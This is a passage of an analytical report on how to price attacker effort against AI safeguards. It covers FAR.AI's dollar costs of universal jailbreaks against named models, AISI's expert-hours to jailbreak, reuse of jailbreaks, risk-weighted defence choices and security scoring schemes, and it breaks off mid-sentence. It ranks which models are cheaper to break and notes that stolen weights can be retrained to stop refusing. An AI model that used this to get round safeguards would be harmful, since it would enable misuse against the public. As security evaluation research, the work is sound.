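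The correction is hard to justify in a measure of attacker effort. An attacker drawing at random from a pool containing ten working attacks will, on average, find one equally soon whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters to the developer, who may be able to fix all ten at once if they are alike. Including $R$ makes the figure partly a measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has.

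The next table shows how much the price depends on the method. The modelled figures are ranges across the four domains where these two models had universal jailbreaks.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| Modelled attacker who runs the short test first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Modelled attacker who runs the long test on every attack | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

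Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every row, and this order held when Timm and colleagues varied the cost model's other settings. The order of domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24 according to the announcement, but the most expensive of the four in the cost model, at $206.

Oddly, the estimated cost also falls as the success threshold rises from 75%, even though a stricter definition of success should make a jailbreak harder to find. This happens because the formula requires a shorter confirmation test at higher thresholds. The dollar figures are best read as a ranking, with only approximate amounts.

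### Where the $14,000 comes from

When a search finds nothing, there is no number of jailbreaks to divide by. The usual solution is the rule of three. If a share $p$ of all possible attacks would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of attacks work, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 330 trials on average to succeed. That is a third of the trials already run, so the lower bound on the attacker's expected cost is a third of the money already spent. By this method, a bound of $14,200 would require a search that cost about $42,600.

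Timm and colleagues keep the cost formula and set $W$ to 3 where no attack was universal. The attacker then expects to try a third of the pool, as under the plain rule, but the cost of testing each attack comes from the formula instead of from what FAR.AI spent.

The published bounds don't quite follow from that formula. Against a model that resists almost everything, an attacker who screens with the short test should pay for about 8 attempts per attack, because nearly every attack fails that test. An attacker who always runs the long test pays for 103, so the bound should be about 13 times higher, yet the report gives $14,200 for both. The figure also hardly changes when Timm and colleagues vary the length of the short test, which suggests that it always includes the cost of all 103 attempts. If so, the bound for the attacker who screens first should be nearer $1,100. The report also gives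 $14,200 for all four models wherever it found nothing, although their developers charge different prices, and it doesn't explain why.

FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares $58, a simple average, with this bound. Measured the same way, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to attack as Grok 4.5 for an attacker who runs every long test. For an attacker who screens first, they cost at least 5 to 11 times as much, if the bound for that attacker is really $1,100. The true gap may be far larger, since these are lower bounds. The expert-guided attacks suggest that it is, since 385 out of 500 succeeded against Grok and none succeeded against the other two.

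An upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that work still allows 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million. The resulting bound on cost applies only to the average, so a lucky attacker may pay much less. If $p$ is 0.3%, they have a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak in their first 100 tries. Timm and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

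### What the price covers

FAR.AI's prices cover the developer's charges for using the model. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques, the software that combines them, the test requests and the automated evaluator. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without these, the figures show relative rather than absolute cost. The prices also leave out the cost of flagged queries, which could be high for some models. The interface to Claude Fable 5 blocked all the unaltered requests before the model answered, and an ordinary customer who sent thousands of such requests might lose many accounts.

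Other omissions make breaking a model look more expensive than it is. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because each needs its own search, and running those searches across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and the $14,000 bound doesn't apply to attackers who use it.

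A successful attack produces detailed and relevant answers, but they may be wrong. FAR.AI's evaluator doesn't check whether the instructions would work, and the people who labelled the 600 answers were not experts in the five domains.

### Expert hours

AISI measures an attacker's effort by the time its own experts, who can adapt their attacks as they go, need to develop a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, and later figures come from tests of OpenAI's models.

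| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Later system, 2024–2025 | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release, 2026 | Cyber | Some within hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release. The rows don't show a trend, because they mix two domains and AISI has found that other kinds of misuse are often much easier to unlock than biological misuse.

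GPT-5.5 can be used to compare this approach directly with FAR.AI's method, because Timm and colleagues also tested that model and found no universal jailbreak among their 1,500 attacks. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so FAR.AI may have faced a harder target. But the results also differed for GPT-5.6, where FAR.AI's attacks all failed against the released model, whereas AISI's experts had succeeded in every earlier round. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

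An expert who learns from each refusal can thus be cheaper than a blind search of a fixed list or a very large automated search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. However, the hours in the table are for some of the most practised people in the field, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Gleave estimates that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safeguards would take a determined expert weeks. Two working weeks at $200 an hour would cost $16,000, which is close to FAR.AI's bound, although the two figures describe different attackers.

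Newer models may take more time or money to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing, but this comparison can't be converted into hours or dollars.

### Finding an attack and using it again

All of these figures are for discovering a jailbreak. Using one that already exists can cost almost nothing. If discovery costs $C$, each use costs $r$, and the jailbreak works $n$ times before the developer stops it, the average cost per use is

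$$\frac{C}{n} + r.$$

This is Schechter's condition about the ten thefts. It protects his $100, but it rarely holds for language models because a universal jailbreak is reusable by definition. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and is used 1,000 times, each harmful answer costs $14 plus the price of the query. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum doesn't pay the $14,000. The 10 minutes in AISI's first row are close to the time it takes just to reuse an attack, because the expert only had to find a published weakness and apply it.

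The value of $n$ depends largely on how quickly the developer reacts. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions. Secret jailbreaks last longer, and Gleave compares them to zero-days, software flaws that are valuable to attackers because the manufacturer doesn't yet know about them. According to FAR.AI's announcement, its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for.

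AISI notes that developers can't patch jailbreaks of open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines, and that users can switch off any additional monitoring. For such a model, $n$ has no limit, so the discovery cost per use shrinks towards zero however much the first attacker paid.

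## Weighting attackers by likelihood and loss

The cost of an attack shows who could afford it. To decide how much protection a system needs, a buyer also has to know how many people are likely to attack it and how much damage they would do. Let $q_k$ be the share of attacks that come from tier $k$, $s_k$ the share of those that succeed, and $\ell_k$ the loss from each success. The expected loss per attack is

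$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k q_k\, s_k\, \ell_k.$$

The worst-case number is $\max_k s_k$, the success rate of the strongest tier. Choosing a defence by this number amounts to assuming that every attacker belongs to that tier. Multiplying the expected loss per attack by the number of attacks per year gives the expected yearly loss, but this doesn't change which of two defences is better if both attract the same attacks.

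### Choosing between two defences

Suppose a company expects most of its attackers to be amateurs who copy published attacks, some to be skilled, and a few to be specialists with plenty of time. It can buy defence A or defence B.

| Tier | Share of attacks | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 90% | 2% | 20% |
| 2. Skilled attackers | 9% | 60% | 30% |
| 3. Specialists | 1% | 95% | 60% |

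B has the better worst-case number, 60% against 95%. But if every breach costs the same, A is much better, because it lets through 8.15% of attacks and B lets through 21.3%:

$$\begin{aligned}A:&\quad 0.9(0.02)+0.09(0.60)+0.01(0.95)=0.0815\\ B:&\quad 0.9(0.20)+0.09(0.30)+0.01(0.60)=0.213\end{aligned}$$

Specialists may do more harm, though. If a breach by a specialist does $L$ times as much harm as a breach by anyone else, the expected losses are $0.072 + 0.0095L$ for A and $0.207 + 0.006L$ for B. B is the better choice when $L$ exceeds $0.135/0.0035 \approx 39$.

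If specialists make only 0.1% of the attacks and amateurs make 90.9%, the choice doesn't change until $L$ reaches about 390. In both cases, the choice changes when the specialists' share multiplied by $L$ is about 0.39, so the company needs to know only whether that product is above or below 0.39. But if it thinks a specialist's breach would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, and can't tell whether specialists make 1% or 0.1% of the attacks, it can't choose between A and B.

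### Averaging over random changes

Some researchers use similar mathematics to weight changes to the input instead of attackers. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between robustness to random changes and robustness to the worst possible change. If $\text{loss}(\delta)$ is the model's error score after a random change $\delta$, their measure is

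$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\text{loss}(\delta)^{m}\big]\Big)^{1/m}.$$

With $m=1$ this is the average error. As $m$ grows, the largest errors count for more, and the measure approaches the worst case.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an image as robust if the model labels it correctly after at least a share $1-\rho$ of random changes. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the accuracy loss on ordinary images in adversarial training, so a model that may ignore those changes can label ordinary images more accurately. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. The second column of results gives the share of images that the model labelled correctly after at least 99% of random changes. PGD, in the last column, is a gradient attack that makes many small updates.

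| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Withstood 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Rice and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The model that did best against random changes did worst against PGD. The 88.6% is useful to someone worried about camera noise, but an attacker searches for the 1% of changes that work instead of picking one at random, and the last column shows that he nearly always finds one. The chance that a random change fools the model therefore doesn't estimate $s_k$ for an attacker who can search, and it is unrelated to $q_k$. The same applies to later work in this line, such as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), which covers cases where the distribution of changes is unknown.

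### When robust training is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use the likelihood of an attack and the loss it would cause to assess whether a company should train a robust model. They argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for one. A 2023 preprint of the paper sets out their cost model.

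Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a mistake on an attacker's input costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attackers' inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

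$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model still breaks even:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss, this reduces to $z = pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack causes ten times the loss of an ordinary mistake, the robust model can be 8.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one, instead of 0.95. If it causes a hundred times the loss, the robust model can be 48 points less accurate.

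Real robust models are less accurate under attack than Raff and colleagues assume. In Robey and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points and raised accuracy under PGD from 1.3% to 47.1%. If a successful attack and an ordinary mistake cause equal losses, a robust model with those figures is worth using only when attacks make up at least 18% of inputs. If a successful attack causes a hundred times the loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Attacks might make up 18% of a spam filter's inputs. For most other systems, robust training is justified only if successful attacks are far more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

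The extra cost of training makes a robust model even harder to justify. If every mistake costs $c$, the robust model saves $c(pA - z)$ per prediction. In Raff and colleagues' example, if the model gives up half a percentage point of accuracy and each mistake costs $1, it saves 0.45 cents per prediction. Recovering an extra $100,000 spent on training would take about 22 million predictions.

To estimate $p$, Raff and colleagues sort attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge. They rate black-box attacks on a deployed model as low likelihood and gray-box attacks as medium, and call both realistic. They rate white-box attacks near zero, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. But anyone has white-box access to a model with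 public parameters, so the near-zero rating can't apply there. Raff and colleagues concede a similar point about software that customers can take apart at home.

They support these ratings with eight cases, taken mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Two involve copying a company's search results or its translation model. The other six are more relevant to robustness.

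| Case | What happened | Remedy that Raff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Researchers found text that made the detector treat a file as harmless, and added it to malware | Robust learning |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy from data the filter left in emails, then transferred attacks from it | None needed, because other parts of the filter still worked |
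| Chinese tax office | Criminals got past face recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Better basic security, with robust learning as a second line of defence |
| Patterned sticker on a hat | Academics used it to defeat face recognition | Human checks, since the sticker is conspicuous |
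| Voice identification | Academics played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Accepting only registered phones |

These cases show that a cheap measure outside the model can sometimes remove most of the risk, but they are weak evidence of how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues also left out cases where people used no algorithm, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. The practical cases that Apruzzese and colleagues collected suggest that real attackers often work without an algorithm, and the list would also exclude most people who try to jailbreak a language model by hand. The low likelihoods therefore apply to attacks that use machine learning, and a company that adopted them for all attackers would underestimate its risk.

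Raff and colleagues do recommend robust learning for the highest-risk models of organisations that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks, organisations whose models other companies build into their own products, and governments and their suppliers, who may face hostile states. They also expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

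### Attackers who respond to the defence

That last prediction shows a weakness in any fixed set of weights. The likelihood of each attack depends partly on the defence, because attackers who fail with one attack may try another.

In the two-defence example, A does better mainly because it stops 98% of the amateurs, but some of them might then buy a better tool or learn a better method. If a quarter of them move up to tier 2, where A stops only 40% of attacks, A lets through 21.2% of all attacks instead of 8.15% and loses its advantage over B. Amateurs have less reason to move up against B, since they already succeed 20% of the time and would succeed only 30% of the time in tier 2.

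Attackers can also move to another system. Someone who wants information that any of several language models could provide has little reason to attack the best defended one when, by FAR.AI's estimates, others are far cheaper to break. A developer that strengthens its safeguards reduces its own losses, but the public may be no safer. A risk-weighted report therefore has to state whose loss it counts. Fixed weights can also understate the benefit of a good defence, because it may lead some attackers to give up.

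Game theory deals with this by calculating the attacker's choice for each defence. If the defender chooses defence $d$ and the attacker can see it, he picks the attack $a$ that gives him the highest expected profit, $\psi_A(a,d)$. The defender works this out in advance and picks the defence that is best for her once he has responded:

$$a^*(d) = \arg\max_a\, \psi_A(a,d), \qquad d^* = \arg\max_d\, \psi_D\big(d, a^*(d)\big).$$

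Suppose an attack costs $1 in tier 1, $50 in tier 2 and $1,000 in tier 3, and anyone who pays can use it. An attacker who gains $100 from a success expects to make $1 from a tier 1 attack on A ($0.02 \times 100 - 1$) and $10 from a tier 2 attack, so he chooses tier 2 and succeeds 60% of the time. Against B he expects to make $19 in tier 1 and lose money in tier 2, so he chooses tier 1 and succeeds 20% of the time. The company should therefore choose B. If he gains only $40 from a success, no attack on A is profitable, so he doesn't attack it, but he still attacks B and succeeds 20% of the time. The company should then choose A.

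To use this method, the defender has to know what the attacker gains and what he pays. Game theorists call this common knowledge: each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that this is unrealistic in security, where attackers hide such things. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker with probabilities. She simulates many possible attackers, each with his own gains, costs and beliefs, and finds the best attack for each. Her estimate of how likely attack $a$ is against defence $d$ is the share of simulated attackers who choose it:

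$$p_D(a \mid d) = \Pr\Big[\,a = \arg\max_{x}\, \Psi_A(x,d)\Big].$$

$\Psi_A$ is the attacker's expected profit, now random because the defender is unsure of it. These probabilities replace the weights $q_k$. Each defence has its own set, which answers the objection that attackers adapt to the defence.

The next table applies the method to the earlier example, with the same attack costs and three kinds of attacker.

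| Gain from a success | Share of possible attackers | Best choice against A | Best choice against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 90% | No attack | Tier 1, succeeds 20% of the time |
| $100 | 9% | Tier 2, succeeds 60% of the time | Tier 1, succeeds 20% of the time |
| $10,000 | 1% | Tier 3, succeeds 95% of the time | Tier 3, succeeds 60% of the time |

Of the possible attackers, 6.4% succeed against A and 20.4% against B, so if all breaches cost the same, the company should choose A. But if the largest group gains $100 instead of $40, its attackers move to tier 2 against A instead of giving up. The success rate against A then rises to 60.4%, while the rate against B stays at 20.4%. The method accounts for displacement, but its answer can depend heavily on guessing what attackers want, which may be no easier than guessing how often they will attack.

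The method also assumes that attackers respond sensibly. Rios Insua and colleagues model each attacker as maximising expected gain given their beliefs. Real attackers may not know the success rates, may stick with a familiar method, or may attack for fun.

The calculation depends on what the attacker can observe. Rios Insua and colleagues assume a white-box attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. Their gray-box attacker lacks some private information, such as the algorithm, though he may know the training data. In their black-box model, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, which fits an attacker who can't query the system better than one who can. The black-box attacker has to guess the defence, so the defender has to predict his guess, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop when the defender has no information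 left to use, then assign probabilities that favour no particular answer.

A test of the approach on spam used a method from *Adversarial classification* (2018). The simulated spammer adds one word that is common in genuine emails and rare in spam. When an email arrives, the filter identifies the original messages the spammer could have turned into it and weights each by the probability that he would have made that change.

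| Filter and emails | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 88.6% | 19% |
| Ordinary filter, under attack | 76.1% | 50% |
| Filter that models the spammer | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The filter that models the spammer was more accurate under attack than the ordinary filter was without any attack. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that allowing for an adversary also stops the filter from relying too heavily on details of its training emails. However, the test covers only one trick by a simulated spammer, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against a spammer whose aims or methods differ from those the model assumes.

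The calculations also become heavy for larger problems. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) move most of the computation into training, where they simulate attacks and teach the classifier to resist them. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) keep the game but let the defender be unsure of the attacker's objective. They prove that the best classifiers in their game need only a few parameters, which makes them practical to compute. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that the standard solution to such games still assumes that both sides agree on how likely each type of attacker is.

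Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, show that ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a model for the strongest attack found on each example, is a special case of this approach. They represent the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs. In the special case, the defender is certain which attack to expect, so the distribution is a single point, and the defender uses a single best estimate of the model's parameters.

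They trained models on handwritten digits with several attacks and tested them on others, including a 50-step gradient attack. A model trained on a random mixture of attack types kept 70% accuracy under that attack, compared with 14% for ordinary adversarial training. This comparison exaggerates the mixture's advantage because their adversarial training used only one-step attacks, which are known to prepare models poorly for stronger ones. In Robey and colleagues' tests on the same digits, with a different limit on changes, models kept 19% accuracy under attack after one-step training and 94% after multi-step training. A fairer comparison is between the 14% and the 67% that Arce and colleagues got by adding random noise to the same one-step attacks, which suggests that uncertainty about the attack can help in training. But the researchers chose the mixture themselves, and its proportions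 aren't estimates of how often real attackers use each method.

### Where the weights could come from

Counts of past incidents are the obvious source for the likelihoods, but they underrepresent attacks that are hard to detect. Suppose the company in the first example receives 900 attacks from amateurs, 90 from skilled attackers and 10 from specialists. It notices half of the amateurs' attacks, a fifth of the skilled attackers' and 2% of the specialists', so it records 450, 18 and, on average, 0.2. Specialists then appear to make 0.04% of attacks instead of 1%, and a breach by one of them would have to cost 1,080 times as much as any other, instead of 39 times, before the company chose B. In most years the company would record no specialist attacks, so it would give that tier a weight of zero and choose A however large the loss might be.

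The company could correct the bias by dividing each count by its detection rate, if it knew the rates. It could estimate them by hiring testers to attack the system and measuring what fraction of their attacks it notices, but this works only if the testers behave like the real attackers. That is hard to arrange when the real attackers are specialists who take care to stay hidden.

Raff and colleagues suggest using random audits to put an upper bound on $p$. People check a sample of the model's predictions against carefully established correct answers. If an audit of 3,000 predictions finds no attacks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of inputs are attacks. Auditors might not recognise an attack, but they can see that the model's answer was wrong, so the error rate is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are successful attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate,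 this bound is about 5%, which is too high to settle most decisions. To lower it, auditors have to separate deliberate attacks from ordinary mistakes.

Rare but catastrophic losses are harder still. Suppose the company could correctly recognise every attack and found no specialists among 10,000. Their share could still be as high as 0.03%, again with 95% confidence. At that share, B is the better choice if a specialist's breach causes more than about 1,300 times the loss of an ordinary one. If the worst breach could kill people or ruin the company, the ratio may be far higher, and the company can't make the choice from its records alone. Waiting for more data is also a poor plan when a single incident would be a disaster.

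Software security has a more systematic way to estimate likelihood. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the incident-response association FIRST, gives each publicly listed vulnerability a probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days. Anyone with records of exploitation can then check the forecasts. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each had a score of 2%, about 20 of them should have been exploited, and if the records show 200, the scores were too low. CVSS, the standard score for a vulnerability's severity, can't be checked this way because it makes no forecast.

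EPSS has limits that would apply to a similar system for machine learning. Its forecasts are based on, and checked against, records of detected exploitation, so both leave out skilled attackers who go unnoticed. It estimates the chance that anyone, anywhere, will exploit a vulnerability, which may differ greatly from the risk to one company. It also doesn't estimate the damage an exploit would cause.

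Jailbreaks are harder to track across organisations than software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability has an official number and affects known versions of a program, so different organisations can tell that they have seen the same one. An attacker can reword a jailbreak in countless ways, and evidence of its use is usually in the developer's private logs. A developer could still forecast what share of next quarter's detected attacks would come from each tier, using definitions fixed in advance, and publish the count afterwards. Because amateurs attack often, this would test the weights for them much sooner than the weight for specialists.

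For the rarest attackers, it may be more useful to publish the success rate in each tier and the threshold at which the decision changes. In the two-defence example, the developer would report that B is the better choice if the specialists' share of attacks, multiplied by the relative loss from their breaches, exceeds about 0.39. Others can check most of that threshold, because it follows from the measured success rates and the shares of the two common tiers, more easily than they can check a judgement about how often specialists attack. A bank and a hobby website could then use the same report and reasonably choose different defences.

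## Attacker levels and severity scores in official and industry schemes

Certification bodies and security companies have graded attacks for much longer than machine learning researchers have. Some of their schemes rate a system by the attackers it can resist, while others rate a single known attack. These ratings measure different things, because a system that is very hard to break can still have one severe flaw.

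### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Licensed laboratories do the tests, and government bodies certify the results. The testers' handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (version 3.1, 2017), has tables for scoring "attack potential", roughly the effort an attack takes. Testers give points for five factors and add them up.

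| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Opportunity (access to the product) | 0 if unlimited or unnecessary, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
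| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built types |

The total determines what kind of attacker could carry out the attack, and therefore which attackers the product resists.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rated level |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
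| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

Suppose an expert can extract the key from a stolen encrypted drive in three weeks, using a restricted design document and specialised laboratory equipment. That scores $4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 17$, so the attack needs moderate potential. But a merely proficient attacker with public information and an ordinary computer can get the key in seven weeks, which scores $7 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10$. Testers keep the lowest total over all the routes they find:

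$$P = \min_{r}\,\big(t_r + e_r + k_r + o_r + q_r\big),$$

where the five terms are the points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment on route $r$. The drive therefore resists only basic attackers. As with Schechter's cost to break, the result is an upper bound.

Taking the minimum over routes also avoids ranking attackers. A layman with two months and an expert with a week both score 7 for time and expertise together, but a product could easily stop one and not the other.

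The tables suit hardware better than language models. If AISI's experts used only public information and ordinary access, their six-hour jailbreak for GPT-5.5 scores 6 points, all for expertise, and the safeguards would not be rated as resistant to any level of attacker. AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks for earlier systems would fall in the same band. Time adds points only after a full day, so the scale would not reflect the improvement between them.

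### Fakes shown to biometric systems

An attacker can try to fool a face or fingerprint reader by showing it a copy of somebody else's face or finger. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login without passwords, sorts these copies into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they require. NIST, the US standards agency, drafted similar levels.

| Level | Effort | Fake face | Fake fingerprint |
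|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than a day, no special skill | Photograph on paper or a phone | Printed image |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Paper mask, or a video in which the face moves and blinks | Cast in gelatin or silicone |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | Silicone mask | 3D-printed copy |

The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, prescribes how to turn results for many fakes into a figure for each level. If $e_j$ is the share of attempts in which fake $j$ passes as genuine, and $F_L$ is the set of fakes at level $L$ or below, the figure is

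$$E_L = \max_{j \in F_L} e_j.$$

Suppose a printed photograph never passes, a photograph on a phone passes 2% of the time, and a paper mask passes 12% of the time. The system's error rate is then 2% at level A and 12% at level B. Averaging the three fakes would give 4.7% and hide how often the mask passes, much as the average scores in the 2017 competition hid the strongest attacks. FIDO also avoids averaging and sets a separate ceiling for each kind of fake. That ceiling was 20% in its first requirements in 2018.

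Biometric levels go out of date as fakes become easier to make. NIST's draft put synthesised voices at level C, but anyone can now copy a voice from a short recording with a cheap online service. A system certified against levels A and B some years ago may never have been tested against an attack that an amateur can now carry out.

### RAND's levels for stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, grades attackers who want to steal a model's weights (its parameters) into five categories, based on the resources available to the operation.

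| Category | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
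| OC5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each of the five security levels matches one attacker category. A developer at security level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in OC3. For the top level, Nevo and colleagues require only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations.

These categories are mostly in order of increasing people, time and money. Insiders fit this order less well, because an employee with access to the weights may succeed where an outside team with a larger budget fails, although a state could recruit the employee.

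RAND's levels cover the theft of model weights rather than adversarial inputs, but they affect how to read a tier table. A thief who has the weights is a white-box attacker and can also retrain the model to stop refusing. If a developer is at security level 3, its black-box results may describe what criminals can do to the model, but not what a determined state can do. The levels are harder to test than a classifier's accuracy, because directly testing a claim about OC5 would require a theft attempt with a billion-dollar budget. Assessors therefore have to rely on the developer's list of precautions and on expert judgement.

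### CVSS and the trouble with adding ranks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a single flaw in software from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association that also runs the exploitation forecasts of EPSS, maintains it. In version 3.1, an analyst answers questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complicated the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed number, and for most flaws the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up and limited to 10:

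$$\begin{aligned}\text{exploitability} &= 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U\\ \text{impact} &= 6.42 \times \big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]\end{aligned}$$

If anyone can easily exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or a user's help, the first four numbers are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is about 3.9. Total losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability count as 0.56 each, giving an impact of about 5.9. The score is 9.8, in the critical band (9 and above).

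In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) object that the answers are only ranks. An analyst can say that high damage is worse than low damage, but not by how much, and FIRST hasn't justified the numbers it assigns. The choice of numbers can change which flaw scores higher. Suppose an analyst rates two flaws on two questions. Flaw X is high on one and low on the other, and flaw Y is medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the flaws tie at 4. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, X leads by 6 to 4. If they count as 1, 4 and 5, Y leads by 8 to 6. All three sets of numbers keep the ranks in order, so the ranks alone can't show which flaw is worse.

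One reply is that experts can choose the numbers to reproduce their own judgement of sample cases. FIRST went further and dropped the formula in version 4.0 (2023). Experts directly compared representative flaws from 270 groups, and the scores follow their ranking. This removes the arithmetic on individual answers, but the scores still depend on the experts' judgement, and a score of 8 still doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 4.

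Another objection is that people use CVSS to decide what to repair first, and severity alone isn't enough to decide that. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. That result counts against CVSS as a guide to which flaws attackers will use, but it doesn't show that the scores rank damage wrongly. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government has stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC is a decision tree with questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and its result is an action instead of a number. Spring helped design SSVC, which avoids his objection because it never adds ranks.

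### 0DIN's score for jailbreaks

0DIN, a programme started by Mozilla that pays people who report weaknesses in AI models, adapted the idea to jailbreaks. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

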